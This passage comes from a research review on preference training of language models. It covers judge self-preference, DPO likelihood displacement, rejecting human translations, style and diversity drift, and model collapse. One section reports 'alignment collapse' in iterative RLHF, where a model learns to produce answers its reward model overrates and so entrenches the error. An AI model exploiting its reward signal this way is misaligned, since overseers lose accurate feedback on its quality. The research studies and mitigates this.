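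Asking the judge to reason before it answers has mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that reasoning reduced undeserved wins. When Roytburg and colleagues' control was applied, reasoning helped some judges, but self-preference tended to rise in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues have the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decides the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style should sway five separate comparisons less easily than one overall impression. In four judges with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%, and they remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers. Much of that average comes from LongCat, whose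 bias fell by 69.9%. In the other three, it must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The longer verdicts also take more computation to produce.

Combining several judges can weaken each one's preference for its own text. Koyama and colleagues combined five image models, with weights fitted to human ratings, and the combined judge favoured each model's captions much less than that model did itself. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one test (56.4 against 56.1) and less on another (59.0 against 61.5). Every verdict requires running all five models, and fitting the weights took about 26,000 human ratings.

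Some researchers have tried to steer the judge by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it reads. They derive the pattern from examples with and without self-preference, so the method depends heavily on which examples they choose. If most apparent cases are really errors on hard questions, as Roytburg and colleagues found, the pattern may suppress something other than self-preference. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so developers who reach a judge only through a company's interface can't use it.

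The obvious precaution for reward models is to build them on a different base from the model in training, but experiments by Malik and colleagues suggest that this can make training less effective. They trained Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning with each of two reward models, both trained on the same preference data. The reward model built on Tulu itself raised Tulu's average over nine benchmarks from 54.1 to 60.4. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it to only 54.5, although it had scored higher as a judge on RewardBench 2 (72.9 against 67.9).

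## What training against human text does to a model's probabilities

Training on a label that ranks a model's answer above the human reference can change the model in unintended ways, even when the label is correct. The gap in likelihood between the two answers can widen while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as in the SPIN experiments.

In the earlier hypothetical pair, changes of +2 and −10 in log-probability gave a margin of 1.2. Training could also reach that margin like this:

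| | Log-probability at the start | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: model output | −40 | −45 | −5 |
| Rejected: human reference | −90 | −107 | −17 |

The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 17) = 1.2, so the implied preference is again 0.77 and the loss is again 0.26. But the chosen answer is now about 150 times less probable than at the start, and the human reference is about 24 million times less probable. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so some other text must have become more probable, but the pair doesn't determine which text.

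During preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall along with the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper describes it as benign when the texts that become more likely are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

The loss makes this outcome easy to reach. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so the chosen answer in the example can gain at most 40 points, but the rejected answer can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero is enough to minimize the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer's probability.

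### Where the probability goes

A small example shows which texts tend to gain probability. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, the last of which is the human text. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the probabilities. One gradient step of size 1 that makes the human text less likely lowers its logit by one minus its probability and raises every other answer's logit by that answer's own probability.

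| | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (the model's favourite) | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| Answer B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| Answer C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| Human text | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

The favourite gains the most probability because it was already the most likely. Only about a third of its gain comes from the human text, and the rest comes from B and C, which nobody rejected. A second step of the same size raises the favourite to 0.81 and lowers B to 0.14, although the human text had almost no probability left to lose.

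Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy answers (ones the model in training did not write) can make even the desired outputs less likely.

Rejecting A, the most likely answer, spreads probability out instead of concentrating it. A step of the same size would lower A from 0.60 to 0.45 and raise B to 0.36, C to 0.12 and the human text to 0.06. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same analysis, gives this as a reason why DPO often works better with on-policy answers, since a rejected answer that the model wrote itself probably had a fairly high probability to begin with. Rejecting a human reference is more likely to concentrate probability because models tend to assign low probability to human prose.

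The example leaves out the chosen answer. A full DPO step pushes the chosen answer up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. With four independent logits, the side effects would cancel exactly, so B's and C's logits would stay the same and the chosen answer would always become more probable. But real answers are long, and after the first word where they differ, the model predicts from two different contexts. The upward push in one context need not cancel the downward push in the other, and both can affect other texts because the model uses the same weights everywhere.

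The thesis proposes a remedy called "extend", which adds the rejected answers to the SFT data before DPO begins. This makes them more likely when DPO starts pushing them down, and the probabilities of other answers then fall more slowly. With human references, this would mean training the model to imitate a text and then to avoid it. Something similar may already have happened in the CPO study, since ALMA's earlier training included human translations from FLORES-200. Those references may therefore have been less exposed to this problem than human text the model had never seen.

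### Similar answers can be worse than unlikely ones

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

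This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The model represents the context as a hidden vector $h$, a list of numbers, and each word $z$ as a vector $W_z$. The logit of $z$ is the inner product of the two, which is high when they point in similar directions. DPO shifts $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which most raises the logits of words whose vectors point that way. The subtraction largely removes the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and what remains may fit "Yes" as well as it fits "No".

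For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how much a pair is likely to lower the chosen answer. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_c, s_r \rangle - \lVert s_c \rVert^2$$

A high score means the two answers look similar to the model. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

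In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests and was then trained to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so one refusal had to be labeled the worse answer. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

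This result complicates the case against off-policy text. The harmful pairs were on-policy, while pairs of clearly different answers from various other models caused no displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as one phenomenon, caused by the push against rejected answers. But Ren and Sutherland's analysis points to unlikely rejected answers as the dangerous ones, while Razin and colleagues' points to those that resemble the chosen answer.

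A human reference can be similar to the chosen answer, improbable under the model, or both. An employee's two plain sentences differ greatly from a chatbot's long answer. They are also shorter, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs with a shorter rejected answer tend to have low scores, so training on such a pair may do little to lower the chosen answer's probability. A professional translation has nearly the same content and length as the machine translation ranked above it, but may use wording to which the model assigns a low probability. Both warnings are therefore most likely to apply to translation.

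### The nearest direct test

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues repeated the CPO experiment with and without human references. They used the same FLORES-200 sentences, ALMA model and three candidates per sentence. In the main runs, they used XCOMET alone to pick the best and worst candidates. They then tested the trained models on the 2022 WMT data.

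One of the measures was chrF, which is similar to BLEU but counts shared short sequences of characters instead of words, and runs from 0 to 100. A model that writes "the conference was postponed" where the human reference has "the meeting was put off" gets a low score, so chrF measures closeness to human wording better than it measures quality.

| | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: chrF | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: chrF |
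|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 81.17 | 49.49 | 80.86 | 58.53 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 81.67 | 50.28 | 81.49 | 59.82 |
| CPO, all three candidates | 83.60 | 47.69 | 81.89 | 59.83 |
| CPO without human references | 81.97 | 50.67 | 81.86 | 60.59 |
| CPO without GPT-4 | 83.16 | 46.82 | 81.35 | 57.91 |
| CPO on ALMA's own samples, best settings | 83.47 | 49.11 | 81.97 | 59.65 |

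In translation out of English, CPO made the model's wording less like the human translators' when the candidates included human references, and more like it when they did not. The same happened on the 2023 test data, where chrF started at 47.31, fell to 44.29 with the references and rose to 48.88 without them.

If the neural metrics are right, training with the references helped translation out of English. KIWI-XXL rose by 2.4 points with them and 0.8 without them. MetricX, a neural error score that takes the human translation into account, fell from 1.83 to 1.64 with them and to 1.78 without them. Some of the lost overlap may therefore be harmless rewording. Into English, where human references most often rank below model outputs, removing them made almost no difference to KIWI-XXL. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show which model's translations people would prefer.

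### Choosing human text did more damage than rejecting it

Taking the references out of the pool removes them from both the chosen and the rejected texts, so this result doesn't by itself show that rejecting human text drives a model away from human wording. The chrF scores in the training data give a rough estimate of how often references appeared on each side. A human reference scores 100 when compared with itself, while ALMA's and GPT-4's translations averaged about 58 and 61. The chosen texts averaged 76 and the rejected ones 78, so human references must have made up roughly 40% of the chosen texts and a little under half of the rejected ones.

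Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also built three datasets in which one source always supplied the chosen translation. The rejected one came from the other two sources and had to have a lower XCOMET score. The table gives the chrF scores:

| Always chosen | Out of English: SFT | Out of English: CPO | Into English: SFT | Into English: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 49.35 | 48.56 | 58.91 | 58.62 |
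| GPT-4 | 50.73 | 50.22 | 60.53 | 60.42 |
| Human reference | 50.12 | 39.81 | 57.73 | 48.75 |

Training the model to prefer human translations made its own translations far less like them in wording. Its XCOMET score, which measures translation quality, also fell from 91.91 to 86.97 when translating out of English. SFT on the same human translations raised XCOMET to 92.35, so they were not bad targets.

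The form of the CPO loss suggests an explanation, though the study did not test it. The loss's preference term has the strongest effect on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, such as those in which it finds the chosen human translation less likely than the rejected machine translation. Training then lowers the probability of a machine translation that the model was likely to write, and as in the four-answer example, that probability spreads to other translations, good or bad.

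In the ALMA and GPT-4 rows, a human reference could be rejected but never chosen. In those rows, CPO's chrF was at most 0.8 points below that of SFT on the same chosen texts. This suggests that the lost overlap in the main experiment came mostly from pairs in which the human text was chosen. The difference between directions is consistent with this, since chrF fell only in translation out of English, where human references are chosen more often.

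However, rejection sometimes did harm. When GPT-4's translation was always the chosen one, CPO lowered the XCOMET score for translation out of English from 91.91 to 90.50, while SFT left it almost unchanged. The rejected texts included ALMA's translations and human ones, so either could have caused the drop. These results are also limited evidence about plain DPO, which ignores how the model initially ranks the two texts and so pushes harder than CPO on a human text that is already much less probable than the chosen one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives", where DPO does not reduce the push enough.

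### Pairs from the model's own samples

To address this, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left out both the human references and GPT-4. They sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA and ranked them by XCOMET, then chose one that scored above ALMA's default translation and rejected one that scored below it.

Of the nine combinations of chosen and rejected translation quality tested, the best had chosen translations averaging about 105% of the default translation's score and rejected ones averaging about 90%. Results were worse when the chosen translation was only slightly better than the default, when the rejected one was very bad or nearly as good as the default, and when the gap between the two was too wide. With the best settings, the model nearly matched the three-candidate version's KIWI-XXL score when translating out of English, and chrF fell by only 0.4 points instead of 1.8.

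One possible reason is that translations from one model share many properties, so ranking them by a neural metric changes the wording less. Another, from the squeezing account, is that a model rarely assigns very low probability to its own rejected samples.

### What each side of a pair contributes

If the chosen answer does most of the work, a developer could drop human references from the rejected side at little cost. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that it does. They derive the model that would minimize the DPO loss with unlimited data, assuming that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $p_c$ and $p_r$:

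$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the rejected texts as among the chosen ones would become about 1,000 times less likely, before rescaling. If people wrote the rejected texts and a model wrote the chosen ones, any answer more typical of people than of that model would be penalized in the same way. Actual training stops well short of this theoretical result.

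Pan and colleagues had a reward model rank five answers per prompt from best to worst. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.7%. When the chosen answer was always the best one, the trained model's win rate varied only from 33.6% to 36.5%, depending on the quality of the rejected answer. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved. SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8%, and DPO with the same chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected ones reached 37.6%.

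For translation out of English, by contrast, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen texts achieved only about a fifth of CPO's KIWI-XXL gain. ALMA already translated nearly as well as its training targets, so it may have had little to gain from imitating them. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of the DPO loss separately and also found a role for rejected answers. The chosen half did most to move the model towards its target. The rejected half at first worked against this, but later influenced behaviour on data unlike the training set, which may be part of why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

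Adding an SFT term, as CPO does, protects the chosen answer from displacement, but Cho and colleagues show that this term can also dominate training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, it pushes the chosen answer's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. A much smaller weight doesn't prevent displacement.

Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can improve by lowering the rejected answer. Wherever the loss uses the rejected answer's current probability, they substitute a mixture:

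$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the starting probability, so its log-probability can drop by at most 0.69. In the hypothetical pair, reaching a margin of 1.2 takes 12 points, so at least 11.3 would have to come from making the chosen answer more likely. Lowering the human text from −90 to −107 would contribute at most 0.69. Cho and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer's probability cannot fall below half its starting value as long as the loss keeps falling, which rules out the drop from −40 to −45.

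### What a rejected answer takes down with it

A preference label applies to a whole text, including the parts that were right. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) measured the consequences in *Style-Debiased DPO* while teaching models new facts. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic texts about 265 articles and stories. They then built preference pairs from questions about those articles and stories, always marking a prepared answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected.

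About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. In one pair, both answers select the right option and explain that the last man on Earth finds the grandeur of the Chrysler Building hollow, but the rejected answer is longer, at 116 words against 76. Across all the multiple-choice pairs, the rejected answer was longer 98% of the time.

After DPO on these pairs, the model's answers shrank from an average of 28 words to 15, and were often just a letter. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to the rejection of long, correct answers, which also made the model less likely to give reasons. The chosen answers gave reasons too, so the model was not just copying them. Accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.6%. At twice the learning rate, the model's answers instead became much longer, more than a third did not follow the required format, and accuracy fell to 47.0%.

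The method reverses the label on pairs where the rejected answer is correct, and weights these pairs so that the overall push for or against a style cancels out. If a third of the rejected answers are wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of one half, because 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. Accuracy rose to a peak of 59.2%, and the model gave reasons again, in answers averaging 200 words. With longer training, the model repeated text until it reached the length limit in 14% of its answers.

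A test on facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for, supports their explanation. DPO reduced accuracy most where the largest share of rejected answers was correct. For a Qwen model, only 13% of the rejected answers were wrong, and accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.49. For a Gemma model, 73% were wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.01.

A human reference rejected for its style is in the same position as the rejected answers in this study, although no person wrote those answers. If an AI judge rejects an employee's correct answer for being too plain, DPO lowers the probability of the correct content as well as the plain style.

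### Separating authorship from everything else

None of these experiments separates the effect of human authorship of the rejected text from the effects of its quality and style. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues came closest with an earlier set of ALMA's own samples. Its average XCOMET scores for chosen and rejected texts almost exactly matched those of the three-candidate pairs, and out-of-English chrF was 49.02 instead of 47.69. But that set also left out GPT-4 and changed both the chosen and rejected texts. Pan and colleagues varied a reward model's scores, and in one of their two datasets the ranked answers included both volunteers' writing and a model's.

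The two detection methods that paired human originals with machine revisions controlled for content better, but their results do not show how training a model to prefer either version affects the quality of its writing.

Authorship can affect DPO only through features of the text such as quality, style, length and starting probability. A cleaner experiment would keep the chosen answers fixed and replace each rejected human reference with a machine text of the same length and human-rated quality. One version would use machine texts that are as unlikely under the model as the human references, and another would use likely ones. If the unlikely machine texts did as much harm as the human references and the likely ones did less, low probability would be the cause. If only the human references moved the model away from human wording, the cause would be their style.

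## Whether repeated rounds carry a model away from human writing

Many pipelines repeat preference training, and each new model writes the answers for the next round. Over many rounds, a model could drift from human writing in style, variety or accuracy. Its visitor guides to Lisbon, for example, might all use the same upbeat phrasing, recommend the same three sights, or direct people to a tram that doesn't run. Each kind of drift can happen without the others, so researchers have to measure them separately.

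### How a judge's taste compounds

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that half of a model's answers are in machine style and half read like human prose. For each prompt, a judge sees two random answers and picks one, and the next model learns to reproduce the winners exactly. Let $p$ be the share of answers in machine style and $q$ the chance that the judge picks machine style when the two answers differ in style. Both answers are in machine style with probability $p^2$, and then the winner must be too. One of each comes up with probability $2p(1-p)$. The share in the next round is therefore

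$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$$

In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, AI models chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, and people did so 36% of the time. With those two values of $q$, the share in machine style changes like this:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks machine style 77% of the time | 50% | 64% | 76% | 86% |
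| Judge picks machine style 36% of the time | 50% | 43% | 36% | 30% |

The change in each round is $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, which is zero only when one style has disappeared or the judge has no preference. Human judges would therefore also eventually eliminate a style, though not the same one.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general result. In their setting, the judge picks one of $K$ answers by the Bradley-Terry rule, and the illustration is the case of two answers and two reward levels. If only winners enter the training data, the average reward climbs to the highest level the first model could produce, and differences in reward vanish. The proof assumes a single model that can reproduce any distribution and a judge that never changes. When several models train on one another's output,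 the effect of human selection can grow, shrink or reverse, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026).

Adding reference data to every round limits the drift. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected answers to reference data, and let $K$ be the number of answers compared in each selection. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. For pairs ($K=2$), this means that more than half of each round's data must be reference data. The reference data can be human text or the first model's output, and in the latter case it keeps later models close to machine text.

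A smaller share may be enough in practice. In the illustration, if a fifth of each round's data is human text in human style, machine style levels off at about 54% under the judge with the 77% preference. With more than about 35% human text, machine style disappears.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested selection on small images of ten kinds of object. They rewarded images that a classifier recognised with confidence, regardless of the kind of object. After repeated rounds of training on only the selected images, some kinds became much more common than others. When two-thirds of the data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal.

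### Style compared with text from before 2023

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured how far models' writing style is from human style. They took the openings of 500 human texts and compared three continuations of each: the author's own, a base model's, and one from the same model after post-training (SFT, preference training and any further reinforcement learning). They kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one.

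For each word in a continuation, the researchers found the longest run of words starting with that word that also appears in a collection of about 600 billion tokens, almost all from before 2023. The table shows the average length of these runs, in words.

| | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
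| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| Student essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The post-trained models were further from the collection than their base models in all five types of text, though the difference was small for opinion pieces, which the collection covers least well. The human scores are partly inflated because the collection includes some of the human texts' sources, so a text can match itself. A base model may also recite parts of a text it saw in pretraining.

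AI detectors showed a much larger difference. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. Part of this gap could come from the prompts, since the base models continued raw text while the post-trained models followed an instruction. But when three pairs of models got the same raw prompt, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher after post-training.

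The researchers then looked for the style inside the models. Each layer of a model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. They averaged this list over the words each model generated and subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $v$. While the post-trained model wrote, they removed the part of each internal state $x$ that lay along it:

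$$x' = x - \langle x, v \rangle\, v$$

Anand and colleagues estimated the direction from 25 prompts at every layer and kept the one whose removal lowered Pangram's detection rate most. On 500 new prompts, removing it lowered the rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models. (They write eight, but their table lists seven.) The rate fell by 36 points in Mistral 7B and by less than 10 points in the other three. In a test on four of the models, removing random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points.

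The direction also contributes to the quality of the text. On a five-point scale, an AI judge rated the altered output about three-quarters of a point lower than normal output for both fluency and relevance, though still higher than the base models' output. In the worst cases the altered text was ungrammatical, so a lower detection rate does not always mean that the writing is more human.

The study cannot show how much of the style comes from preference training. Anand and colleagues suggest that SFT has the strongest effect. In Tulu 3, removing the direction after SFT lowered Pangram's detection of student essays by 51 points, but removing it after DPO made no difference. However, Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tulu model's texts, so DPO may have spread the style across several directions instead of adding little to it. In Olmo 3, removing the direction after SFT raised detection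 in four of the five types of text.

Olmo 3's preference pairs mostly compare one model-written answer with another, so a model can move away from human style even when no human text is on the rejected side.

### Overused words

Some researchers trace specific habits to preference training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. From the base model to the post-trained one, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4 to 125. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did.

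To test whether human raters could be the cause, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of machine-written abstracts on the same topic, one with many of these words and one with few. Raters picked the abstract with more of them in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. The evidence for this slight preference is weak. The main significance test treats all the choices as independent. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs, and its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 points. By that measure, 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. When the abstract with more of these words included "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time.

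If the preference is real, training could amplify it. Ferbach and colleagues show that when the judge picks from a very large number of answers, $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one run of reward maximization with $\beta = 1/t$. One run at $\beta = 0.1$, carried to its optimum, therefore has the same effect as ten rounds. A 52.4% preference corresponds to odds of 1.10 to 1, so ten rounds would multiply the odds by $1.10^{10}$, or about 2.6, and turn an even split into 72% to 28%. Actual training usually stops well before the optimum.

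*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes another habit, the "Not X. Y" construction, to human feedback. In this construction, a model denies one description to assert another. The paper acknowledges that the attribution is an inference, because it compared post-trained models with people rather than with their base models.

### Lost variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how varied Olmo 3 7B's answers were over the course of its training. At each stage, they had the model write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared a "Think" version that reasons before answering, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and versions that went straight to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

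| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Olmo lost the most variety during SFT, when it learned to imitate answers by a few other models. The Think version, whose examples came from two models, lost the most at that stage. It then had little left to lose during DPO, whereas the Instruct version lost another 23 points. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety by how predictable each answer becomes after earlier ones, and found a decline at every stage of the older Olmo 2 7B.

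More varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, the Think version's vocabulary variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

These studies compare a model before and after one course of training, so they don't show what repeated rounds would do. Experiments that did repeat preference training had mixed results. Answers more than doubled in length in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, but five rounds of training brought Uhlig and colleagues' translations closer to human wording.

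### When the model shapes its own judge

In the illustration the judge never changes, but developers often retrain a reward model on comparisons of the current model's answers so that it can catch new flaws. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can backfire because the model influences what the next reward model learns. In the failure they call "alignment collapse", the model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, those answers fill the next dataset, and retraining reinforces the error.

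Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $J$ its training objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for drift. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the weights of the reward model after retraining on that model's answers. A change in $\theta$ then affects the objective in two ways:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

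Standard training uses the first term and ignores the second, the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which puts an approximation of it back. If the reward model learns from true scores $U$ with a squared-error loss, the correction added to an answer's reward is proportional to

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) \rVert^2$$

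An answer with a true score of 5 loses reward if the reward model gives it 8 and gains reward if the reward model gives it 3. The squared term measures how easily training on that answer would change its score. Since developers don't know $U$, a second version estimates the error from the last retraining. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using another small Llama model to supply the "true" preferences. An AI judge compared each version with standard training on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common falsehoods. The version with access to the true preferences won 63.2% of decided comparisons, and the version without access won 54.6%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on an outside source of correct judgments.

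The theory allows for data with no human-written text, but it requires correct preference labels for new answers in every round. If the labels come from a judge that favours machine style, $U$ represents that judge's preferences, and FPO would optimise for them more accurately. The proof also assumes that each dataset has a single best reward model, which is generally not true of large neural networks. In the researchers' smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

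### Collapse without a judge

Even without a judge, models can deteriorate if each one trains on the previous one's output. In this process, called model collapse, rare features tend to disappear first. If a dialect word appears in one in 1,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error that build up over the rounds: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training may be imperfect.

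The most pessimistic results assume that no human data remains after the first round. For data from a normal distribution (a bell curve), *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on the expected distance from the original after $T$ rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{T^2 d}{128\pi n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the smallest sample used in any round and $d$ is the effective number of dimensions. The bound implies that collapse is certain but can be slow. With 100 samples per dimension, the bound reaches 0.63 after about 200 rounds.

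*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the original data bounds the error in a series of linear models, each trained on data from earlier ones. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, the error from round $i$ is diluted to an amount proportional to $1/i^2$. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded. The original data make up only $1/n$ of the training set after $n$ rounds, but the bound requires keeping them in it.

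Small language models trained on simple children's stories also got worse when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or improved when the stories accumulated. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test did not measure the effect of keeping human-written text. Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses vanished. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

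Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, assume instead that a fixed ratio $\mu$ of fresh human data to synthetic data arrives in every round. They conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Their theorem gives a ratio that is sufficient, however, and it can be far more than necessary. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1% and the model samples from its probabilities unaltered, the theorem requires at least 20,000 human samples for every synthetic one. But in that case, if training makes no errors, their equation for the model's probabilities $\theta$ reduces to

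$$\dot\theta = \mu\,(\theta_{\text{human}} - \theta)$$

This converges to the human distribution for any positive $\mu$, so the large number comes from the method of proof, at least in this simple case.

Two other summaries of the theory are compatible, though they seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* claims that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, while *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both can be true because a model's error can stay bounded even when more data no longer reduces it.

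### Distance is not the same as harm

A model's writing can differ greatly from typical human writing because it is better. A correct proof of a hard theorem is unlike almost everything people write, and a translation that improves on every human version must differ from them all. Losing variety can also be an improvement if the lost answers were wrong.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was among correct answers. The share was less than 10% on one set of programming problems, where the rest of the loss came from having fewer wrong programs. It was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable format rules. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a study in which preference-trained models wrote code with less varied wording but a wider range of working solutions, mainly because more of their programs were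 valid.

Whether the change in stories is harmful depends on how many a person reads. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who asks for one story may well get a better one, while a teacher who asks for 16 examples gets much less choice.

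Outside checks can limit how much a judge's style preference affects which outputs are kept. Suppose that in the illustration a test settles half of the mixed pairs, and that style has no bearing on which answer passes. Machine style then wins 50% of the pairs settled by the test and 77% of those settled by the judge, or 63.5% overall. After three rounds, its share reaches 70% instead of 86%. If the test settles every mixed pair, the share stays at 50%.

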